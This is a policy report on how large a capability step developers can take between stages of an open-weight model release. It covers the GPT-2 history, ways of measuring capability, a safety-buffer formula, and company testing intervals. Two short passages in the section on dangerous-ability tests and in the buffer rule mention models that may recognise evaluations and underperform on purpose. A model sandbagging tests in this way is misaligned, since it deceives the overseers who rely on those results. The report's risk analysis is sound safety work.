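# How large a capability step to take between stages of a model weight release

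## Staged weight release and why the size of each step matters

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model responds to an input. A company can keep its model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. The weights hold what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, so anyone who has them can reuse the model, alter it or adapt it to a new purpose.

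A staged weight release spreads publication over several models of increasing ability. The developer publishes a weaker model, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to decide whether to publish a stronger one. This evidence is more useful when the step between the models is small. Most of what people learned about the weaker model probably still holds for one that is only slightly stronger, but if the next model is far stronger, the developer may know very little about what it is about to release, however carefully it watched.

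### Why nobody can take a release back

After launch, a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, cut off an abuser, add safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for any copy that somebody downloads. Whoever downloads it can fine-tune the copy (train it further on other data), remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent with access to tools, and pass the result on, all without the developer's consent and possibly without its knowledge. The proposal also lists benefits of releasing weights, including private local use, reproducible research and independent auditing, and these are why developers still publish weights.

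Deleting the original file does little because copies survive wherever people have stored or rehosted them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make anyone install an update, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once. OpenAI considered this when it postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to allow more safety testing. "This one can't be deprecated," said Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

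Developers can't recall released weights, so evidence of harm that emerges after a release comes too late for that model. Staging lets them use that evidence to decide whether to release the next one. This helps only if each capability step is small enough that the newly released model doesn't do unacceptable harm. The size of the step affects both how much developers can learn about the next model from the earlier stage and how much harm they risk if the next model surprises them.

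### GPT-2, the first staged release

The practice got its name from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published in February, announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI withheld this model out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI recast its position as a "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). An update to the February post then defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", intended to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate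 the effects of each release before the next.

Four releases followed one another over nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Step from the previous release | Credibility score, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | about 2.9 times | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | about 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | about 2.0 times | 6.91 |

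The step sizes are this report's own calculations from OpenAI's parameter counts. (In its early posts, OpenAI labeled the three smaller models 117M, 345M and 762M.) OpenAI did not explain in any of its posts about the GPT-2 release why it spaced the sizes this way. All four models existed by May, when OpenAI published sample outputs from each, so the spacing probably reflects what the researchers had already trained rather than a view about how much risk one step should add.

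OpenAI did explain how it weighed each release. Before the May release, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would replicate the work, which uses it could observe, and which uses experts thought it was missing. It judged the risk of misuse higher for the 355M model than for the 124M one, but substantially lower than for the largest. Staging also let OpenAI consider what happened after one release when deciding on the next. In August, it said that research by its partners, or malicious use of the newly published 774M model, could still change its plan for the final stage.

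OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from models of different sizes. The score rose by 0.65 points between the 355M and 774M models, but by only 0.19 between the 774M and 1.5B models, though each step roughly doubled the model's size. OpenAI wrote in November that the second increase seemed low and that this made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model, which it then did.

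A straight line through the two earlier credibility scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have put the largest model at about 7.3 (own calculation), higher than its actual score. But two points make a poor trend line, and the estimate could just as easily have been too low. Perceived credibility is also only one of the things that might matter. A score with a fixed maximum can level off while other abilities keep improving, and OpenAI reported in the same post that larger models' output was harder for software to distinguish from human writing.

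The score of 6.91 came from a direct test of the 1.5B model, in which people read its text before OpenAI published the model. The earlier stages only provided a comparison. A score of 6.91 is not enough by itself to decide whether to publish, but it is more useful alongside the 6.72 for a model that had been public since August, and for which OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Peter Eckersley, then director of research at the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, told MIT Technology Review that the exercise was a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that it had achieved much, because others could replicate the model easily, but thought it might set a precedent.

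### Larger models or wider access

Staged release became an established practice after GPT-2, but the term's meaning changed. *Staged release*, a forum post on how AI companies should stage their releases, describes the change. For GPT-2, the term meant publishing a less powerful version before the full one. Once most leading models were available only through their developers' servers, it came to mean almost any limited initial release, such as one with few users or with some features switched off.

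*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists staged release as one of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Its two examples were staged in very different ways. OpenAI released GPT-2 one model size at a time. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, was a single model. The company first offered it on its own servers in 2022 and intended to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes staged release as opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can monitor uptake at each point. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes weights, details one such path. Access begins with a limited group who can query the model, widens to the public under monitoring, and may end with open weights.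 At some point in this process, customers can also fine-tune the model on the company's servers.

When a developer gradually widens access to one model, the model stays the same and the developer can restrict access again at any point until it publishes the weights. In a series of weight releases, the model changes each time and every stage is permanent. The question of how large a capability step to take arises only in the series, so "staged release" will mean the series from here on. A stage is one public release of weights in a planned series of increasingly capable models. The step, written S, is the factor by which some stated measure, such as parameter count, rises from one stage to the next. A developer can also give each new model in the series a period of limited access before publishing its weights.

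### Why not simply test the next model?

An obvious objection is that the developer already has the next model, so it can test that model directly and doesn't need to infer anything from a weaker one.

Developers do test models directly, and their methods have improved a lot since 2019. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations for dangerous knowledge and skills, gave four outside organisations early access, and then fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. The last test matters most for open weights, because the company assumes that users can remove any tendency to refuse. The fine-tuned versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattack tasks than existing open-weight models did. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a similar principle in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing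 its most capable model weights* (2026), its policy requires any model intended for open release to be tested without the safeguards that protect its hosted service, since people who download the weights will run the model without them.

*Staged release* acknowledges that staging looks unnecessary if a company's tests reveal every dangerous ability, if it leaves a margin in case they don't, and if it monitors use and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. The post adds that no company seemed to be doing all of this very well. But the argument concerns closed models, and two of its conditions fail once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer monitor use or keep its safeguards in place. A developer that released weights without staging would therefore have to rely entirely on the quality of its tests and the size of its margin.

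Even very good tests of what a model could do for somebody who means harm can't show whether such people turn up, what they attempt or whether it works. The GPT-2 partners produced evidence about both capability and actual use. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then generate propaganda for them. Only the public record of the released models could provide evidence of whether anyone was doing this. That record has limits too. Solaiman notes that some effects may escape detection before deployment, and that afterwards people may struggle to trace a harm to a particular system.

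Modification by outsiders raises a similar difficulty. Thinking Machines imitated it with its own fine-tuning, but one company can try only so many methods before a release, and outsiders can keep trying others afterward. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which people have deliberately removed the guardrails, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Some modifications serve uses the developer did not list. In February 2019 OpenAI listed writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as expected uses, and by August a developer had turned GPT-2 into a code-completion tool.

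The evidence on how defenders respond is more mixed. Some of their work can start before release. In May 2019, OpenAI published samples that included text from the two models it was still withholding, so that researchers could begin building detectors. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 independently, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed detection work more than it slowed replication, since such models were themselves the best tools for spotting their own text. Developers can't learn from laboratory tests whether the people who need a detector will install it, or how attackers will adapt once they do, until a model is public.

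So the developer bases each decision on laboratory tests of the model it is about to publish and on the record of misuse, modification and defence outside the laboratory, which concerns an earlier and weaker model. To use that record, the developer has to assume that people will treat the next model much as they treated the last. This assumption was at least reasonable for GPT-2, where each step multiplied the number of parameters by two to three. If OpenAI had gone straight from the smallest model to the largest, a step of about 12.6 times (own calculation), it would have been relying on people's experience with a model that was much worse at producing coherent text.

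The earlier model in a staged release can come from another developer. Thinking Machines judged Inkling by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add to what existing models already made possible. It could do this because comparable or stronger models were already available for download. In effect, other companies had run the earlier stages for it. Developers lose this help as open-weight models approach the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A developer at the front of the open-weight field can consult only the public record of weaker models.

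Hardly anyone has studied how large a step in a staged weight release can be while the evidence from earlier stages still limits the risk of the next. Thinking Machines lists related questions as open: how much a developer must know before moving to the next stage, how much it should allow for uncertainty, and how big a change in capability should make it stop. DeepSeek's policy requires a sufficient safety margin before the company may publish its most capable models, but TechNode's account of the policy gives no figure for that margin. The closest evidence comes from work on other problems, such as companies' decisions about how often to re-test a model during training and research on how well small models predict large ones.

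## Choosing the scale on which a step is measured

OpenAI's four GPT-2 models differed in little except size, so parameter counts gave a fair idea of the steps between them. Developers have since found many other ways to improve a model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scores 145.0 on the general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scores 129.0 with more than ten times as many parameters. Measuring the step from the Meta model to the Alibaba one in parameters would therefore make it look like a drop in capability.

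A developer can measure a step in effective compute, in points on an index like Epoch's, in scores on tests of the dangerous ability itself, or in the length of the tasks a model can complete. The same two models can be close on one scale and far apart on another, and there is no fixed way to convert between scales.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can know it before they train the model, so it is useful for planning, but a raw count doesn't reflect better methods. Anthropic (2023) therefore used effective compute in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out when the company would test its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have required without improvements in technique. If a new technique achieves the same result with a third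 of the compute, a model trained with it using 10 units has an effective compute of 30.

Nobody can count this quantity directly. Anthropic planned to track it through the models' capabilities, and gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. Anthropic did not spell out the conversion, but the obvious way is to train several models of different sizes with one fixed method and fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts loss from compute. A common form is

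L = L₀ + a / C^b

where C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that the developer estimates from those models. The developer then measures the new model's loss and solves for C.

The weakness of this scale is that the exponent b tends to be small, so small errors in the loss or in the fit cause large errors in the step. If b is 0.05, quadrupling the compute lowers the removable part of the loss by less than 7%, and a 1% error in that part changes the estimate of effective compute by about 22% (own calculations).

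Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* describes effective compute similarly, as a single measure of performance that combines model size, data, compute and algorithmic progress. It also says that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large, although Google cautions that there is no direct relationship.

The estimate makes sense under compute-optimal training, which means dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text so as to get the lowest loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a fixed C, a larger model has to make do with less text. Suppose the loss depends on both:

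L = L₀ + p / N^α + q / D^β

For a fixed C, this is smallest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, so model size and the amount of text grow in the same proportion, and compute grows with the square of size. Six times the compute then gives a model √6, or about 2.45, times as large, near the top of Google's range. The bottom of the range would need an exponent of about 0.39, with the developer putting more of the extra compute into text (own calculations).

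By the same rule, doubling a model's size means quadrupling its compute. The largest GPT-2 has 12.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would have taken about 160 times the compute to train (own calculation). But if OpenAI trained every size on the same amount of text, it took only 12.6 times the compute. The rule therefore can't be used without knowing how the developer trained the models. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and their training compute depends on the number of active ones. The "A3B" in the Alibaba model's name means that 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active.

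### What training compute leaves out

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Each additional token uses compute at run time, which isn't counted as training compute. Developers teach models to reason like this mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning does count as training compute, but there's no reason to expect an operation spent on it to add the same amount of capability as an operation spent on predicting text.

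Adding reasoning can raise a model's capability score substantially without a new base model. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on the same base as V3 and released it less than a month later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on its index, and the 90% intervals do not overlap. Epoch also finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That comparison covers many companies, so some of the difference may come from other changes that arrived with reasoning.

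Anyone who downloads published weights can let the model reason for as long as they can afford. A step between two models that looks small when both answer briefly may be much larger when both reason at length, so the developer should test them with the reasoning budget a determined user could afford.

Distillation also makes training compute an unreliable measure of a step. A developer distils a model by training it on the output of a larger, stronger one (the teacher), so that the small model picks up some of what the teacher learned using much more compute. Counting only the small model's own training compute understates the step, while adding all of the teacher's compute overstates it, because the small model picks up only part of the teacher's ability. The developer therefore has to measure what the small model can do. This matters for a series of weight releases because the most likely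 teacher is a stronger model that the developer has not released.

Training on one subject can also improve a model's abilities in that subject without much changing the total compute or the average loss on general text. For example, a developer might add a modest amount of text on network security, or reinforcement learning on security tasks, and the model may become much better at attacking networks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in particular has brought gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

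In their early policies, Anthropic and Google both allowed for some of this by also committing to test again after three months of fine-tuning progress, however much compute they had used. Effective compute is defined by performance, so in principle it can include all these improvements. In practice it includes only those that change results on the test the developer uses to track it, and general text loss is a poor test for most of them.

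### A general capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures performance without reference to compute. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It fits a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, so that

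expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases from there. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

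Epoch's scale is set by two arbitrary values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and every other score follows from them. A gap of 3.2 points separates one version of GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, from one version of GPT-5 mini, at 142.0. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the nano version scored 8% and the mini version 19%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point is about 26 days of progress by the leading models (own calculation).

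Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. In its table, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model for writing software, scores 95.6, while Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size released on the same day, scores 117.0. A developer that released Yi-34B and then the coding model would record a step of minus 21 points, whether or not the second model was better at writing malicious code.

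Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic computes its own version of the index from a different set. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 7 points above Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's version, based on scores read off a chart. On Epoch's version, the difference is 5 points. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds data, so a developer should take both scores from the same fit. The developer should also compute the uncertainty of the difference directly, because the published intervals are for individual models' scores.

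Anterola and colleagues use differences on the index in a proposed common test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. They divide the gain between two of a company's leading models by the time between the releases, and compare this rate with the company's earlier trend. Their threshold is five times the trend over at least three months. Claude Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That rate is 2.7 times the trend, which is below the threshold.

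Dividing by time suits their question, but a staged release should measure the step as the difference $Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁$ alone. If Anthropic had waited a year to release the same model, the rate would have fallen to about the old trend, but the step would still have been 16 points. A longer wait might give people more time to learn about the earlier model, but it doesn't make the next model any more similar to it.

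### Tests of the dangerous ability

The most direct approach is to test the ability that could do harm. The unit is usually the percentage of questions answered or tasks completed, and its meaning depends entirely on the test. The table lists biology scores that Anterola and colleagues collected next to Epoch's index. The VCT tests practical laboratory knowledge in virology, and human experts score about 22% on it. In the uplift trials, Anthropic measured how much better people did at a laboratory planning task with the model's help.

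| Model | Epoch's index | VCT score | Uplift trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | about 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | about 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | about 42% | slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | about 41% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 52% | – |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by 12 points and the VCT score by about 7 percentage points. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the index rose by less than 9 points but the VCT score rose by about 11 percentage points. The VCT scores are approximate and come from different sources, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figures, but they don't support using a general index in place of a biology test.

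The uplift trials measure something closer to actual harm, and on that scale the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was slightly negative. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the change could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and underperformed. A developer that treated the result as proof that there was no step would be taking a large risk on weak evidence.

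Tests also show little difference between models near the top and bottom of their scales. Leading models already score close to the maximum on a set of long-form questions about biological threats, so the next model will show almost no gain, however much better it is. The same problem occurs when a test is so hard that both models fail nearly everything.

Even a test with plenty of room for scores to rise may cover the wrong part of the problem. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain of stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from their paper, that an attacker has a 50% chance at a stage that needs information and a 1% chance at one that needs laboratory skill. Perfect information would raise the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%, while raising the chance at the laboratory stage to 10% would raise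 the overall chance to 5%. A domain test is therefore most useful if it covers the stage that now holds attackers back.

### The length of task a model can complete

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

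The natural unit is a doubling of the horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task much faster than the two hours a person would need. Its success rate on such tasks averages about half but varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

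Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data, letting the difficulty of a task vary freely with its length, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

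Data are scarce for long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. It described results above 16 hours as unreliable. A further update in November added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

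Some of the uncertainty matters less for a step than for a single score. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A step is a ratio of two horizons, so an error that affects all tasks alike cancels out, but one that grows with task length does not. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause an error of the second kind.

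Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon, but Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply that conversion to other kinds of work.

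### A small step that is also a large one

In July 2025, Alibaba published two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Thinking). Both have 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. The table compares them with Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using Epoch AI's scores.

| Pair of open-weight models | Step in parameters | Step on Epoch's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
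| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | about 8.8 times | 10.1 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | about 5.8 times | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct to Thinking | none | 5.7 points |

The Qwen models are further apart on the index than the two larger Llama models, even though there is no step between them in size. The 5.7-point difference between the Qwen models is about five months of progress at the leading models' recent pace (own calculation), and their 90% intervals, 135.4 to 141.0 and 142.7 to 147.6, do not overlap.

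A larger model can also bring no measurable gain on the index. Thinking Machines' full Inkling model scores 148.7 and Inkling-Small scores 150.2, with overlapping intervals.

The Llama models allow a rough conversion of the Qwen step into compute. If Meta trained all three on the same amount of text, compute rose in proportion to model size. A gain of 5.7 points would then take about 3.4 times the compute at the rate of gain between the 8B and 70B models, and about 18 times at the rate between the 70B and 405B models (own calculations). The higher figure is especially uncertain because the intervals for the two larger models overlap. Even the lower figure is well above 1, the ratio that would mean no step.

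### Let the larger step govern

A developer should measure each step on one general scale and on a domain scale for each dangerous ability that concerns it, and treat the largest result as the size of the step. The general scale, which can be effective compute or a capability index like Epoch's, offers some protection against abilities that nobody thought to test. The domain scales show when a model has improved mostly in one dangerous area.

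To compare the results, the developer needs them in the same unit, so it can use its earlier models to estimate how much effective compute would normally have produced each gain. Suppose a fourfold increase in effective compute raised scores on a cyberattack test from 27% to 38%, and the next model scores 62%. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), the new gain is about twice the old one, so it counts as two fourfold steps, or a 16-fold increase in effective compute. Even if test loss indicates only a fourfold step, the developer should plan for S = 16 (own illustration).

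This conversion assumes that the earlier relationship continues, and the Llama figures show how unstable it can be. Where several past pairs give different rates, the cautious choice is the rate that gives the larger step. The developer also needs to test both models with the same tools, the same generous run-time budget and equally thorough elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do). Otherwise it may be measuring a change in its own testing.

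Taking the largest of several noisy results will sometimes exaggerate the step, and the more tests a developer runs, the more often this happens. The developer can limit the problem by choosing a few scales in advance and repeating any test that gives a surprising result. Some exaggeration is acceptable, because a false alarm delays the release, while an underestimate can put a dangerous model permanently in public hands. If a test has hit its ceiling, the developer should treat the domain step as unknown and find a harder test before publishing the weights.

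## Deriving the largest step from a safety buffer

Whether a developer should take a next step of a factor of 16 in effective compute depends on how far its latest model sits below the level at which publishing weights would be unacceptable, and on how badly it may have misjudged that distance. If the developer can express both as factors of effective compute, it can find the largest acceptable step by dividing the distance by the possible error.

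Nobody seems to have published this calculation for weight releases, so the derivation below is this report's own. Its main ideas come from policies that AI companies wrote to decide how often to test closed models during training.

### The buffer rule

The threshold of concern, T, is the capability level at which public weights would add an unacceptable risk of serious harm. The alert threshold, A, is a lower level. When a model's test results reach it, the developer stops releasing models and investigates. Both thresholds are measured in effective compute, and the safety buffer is their ratio, B = T / A.

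Suppose the latest published model tested below A. The next one could still end up above T for three reasons. First, it is stronger by the step, S. Second, the tests may have understated what the latest model could do, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. The measurement allowance, E, is the largest factor by which real capability may exceed the test result. Third, people who download the weights may raise the model's capability beyond what the developer tested, by a factor of up to G, the post-release gain.

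These factors multiply. The table shows how they combine when the latest model tested at M. In the example, A is 10 units, T is 60, S is 2, E is 1.5 and G is 2.

| Level of effective compute | Upper limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test result of the latest model | M, which is below A | just under 10 |
| Real capability of the latest model | E × M | just under 15 |
| Real capability of the next model | S × E × M | just under 30 |
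| Next model after outsiders have improved it | S × E × G × M | just under 60 |

Since M is below A, and T equals B × A, the last row stays below T whenever

S × E × G ≤ B

or, solved for the step, S ≤ B / (E × G). In the example B is 6 and E × G is 3, so the largest step is 2.

If E × G is larger than B, the formula gives a step below 1. The evidence then doesn't support publishing even a model only as strong as the last one, and the developer has reason to worry about the model it has already published.

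E appears only once because S is the ratio between the two models' real capabilities. If the tests miss about the same share of each model's ability, the ratio of the test results gives the right S. But a stronger model may be better at recognising a test and holding back, or may need tools that the testers didn't think of. In either case, the test results understate the step, so the developer should use the upper end of its estimate for S.

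A developer will normally also test the next model directly. If that model tests below A, and the developer trusts the result, E × G ≤ B is enough and the size of the step no longer enters the calculation. The full rule is stricter because it covers the case where the newest test goes wrong. The developer can check its tests of the earlier model against what outsiders have since got that model to do, but it can't do this for a model that outsiders haven't used. If the step satisfies the full rule, the next model stays below T even if the tests missed everything new about it, provided the estimates of B, E and G hold.

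### Applying the rule to Anthropic's 2023 policy

In 2023 Anthropic undertook to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to set its alert thresholds a factor of six below the levels that concerned it. Treating the test interval as the step gives

E × G ≤ 6 / 4 = 1.5

A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings. The step uses 2 of them, which leaves 0.6 to cover both errors in the tests and anything outsiders might add. With the scaling-law exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, a 2% error in the removable part of the loss would use up all of that 0.6 (own calculation).

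Anthropic wanted the extra room mainly so that it could keep training while the model was being tested. Thorough tests take time, partly because the testers may have to fine-tune the model first. If a training run uses compute at a steady rate, a factor of 1.5 lets it continue for half the time it has already taken. A run that reached its test point after 60 days could continue to day 90 (own calculation), but that would leave nothing for E or G.

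The same margin also had to help account for tests run during training, when a model may do worse than it will after later fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could truly put an upper limit on what a generative model can do. In the buffer rule, this means nobody knew how large E could be.

The figure of 1.5 makes the policy look somewhat tighter than it was, because Anthropic had already included part of G in the threshold. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could reach the dangerous level immediately or after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training, using the best techniques known at the time. The remaining margin had to cover only more expensive modifications and techniques not yet invented. A developer that defines its threshold in the same way should leave the cheap modifications out of G to avoid counting them twice.

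A finished model doesn't get stronger while people test it, so a publisher's buffer needs no room for continued training. But Anthropic's plan also relied on remedies that a publisher doesn't have. If a model turned out to have passed the threshold during training, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If it learned that a model already in use was more capable than the tests had shown, it would stop adding customers and strengthen the safeguards. It expected the buffer to make withdrawing a model altogether rarely necessary.

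A buffer of six might be reasonable for a company with those options but too small for one that is about to publish weights. If E is 1.5 and G is 2, a fourfold step needs a buffer of 12 (own illustration). Anthropic required that any model at the dangerous level withstand experts' attempts to misuse it, including by modifying its weights, before the weights could be released. It wrote that meeting this requirement might be difficult or impossible.

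The sixfold buffer was a design target that Anthropic could not verify. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic placed the alert at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Confirming that this lies a factor of six below the threshold of concern would require knowing how much effective compute a model at the threshold would have, and no such model existed. The policy allowed for error in both directions. Anthropic would write new tests if the old ones proved too cautious, and would consider testing more often if a model slipped past them.

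### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold intervals

Three other companies published intervals of this kind within nine months of Anthropic's policy. All concerned tests of the company's own models, and none limited the step between public weights. The last column applies the buffer rule to each interval (own calculations).

| Company and date | Test at each increase of | Stated buffer | Room left for E × G |
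| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times effective compute | 6 times | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times effective compute | none | unknown |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times effective compute | 6 times | 1 |
| NAVER, June 2024 | 6 times "performance" | none | unknown |

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this as twice as frequent as Anthropic's schedule, which is correct if frequency is measured in doublings of effective compute.

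But a shorter interval isn't safer by itself. If the alert threshold and the threshold of concern are the same, a model can fall just short at one test and be at almost twice the threshold by the next. With Anthropic's figures, a model that just missed the alert would be at two-thirds of the threshold of concern at its next test. OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a buffer, and promised to act if it expected a model to reach a given risk level. thezvi wanted a firmer commitment, under which the company would stop as soon as further development could plausibly take a model to that level. He also thought a company should set its thresholds lower to allow for the capabilities that people on the internet will get out of a model after release, which is in effect an argument for including E and G.

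Google set its safety buffer equal to the interval between its tests. It planned early warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. In the worst case, the next test would therefore happen just as the model reached that level. Google allowed for the other two factors elsewhere. Its definition of a model's capabilities included what people could foreseeably add by fine-tuning the model or building tools around it, and the word "confident" suggests that Google meant to design the tests with some allowance for error. Whether that was enough depends on tests that Google had not yet written. It described the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it in place by early 2025.

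The South Korean internet company NAVER (2024) planned to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It didn't define a sixfold rise, which is impossible on many tests. A model that scores 20%, for example, can't score 120%. NAVER suggested the amount of computing as an indicator, so the trigger was probably six times the training compute. The trigger applied only to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Misuse is the main worry with public weights, and NAVER assessed it separately, based on each system's purpose. The trigger doesn't appear in NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which is about the safety of services that combine several models.

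None of the four companies published evidence for its number. Anthropic came closest to giving a reason by explaining why tests had to come at intervals and why the buffer should be larger than the interval. That argument supports B > S, but it would equally support an interval of 3 with a buffer of 5, or an interval of 10 with a buffer of 15. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might call for a test at every doubling, which implies that the interval should depend on the stakes. OpenAI called its risk thresholds speculative and gave no reason for choosing a factor of two.

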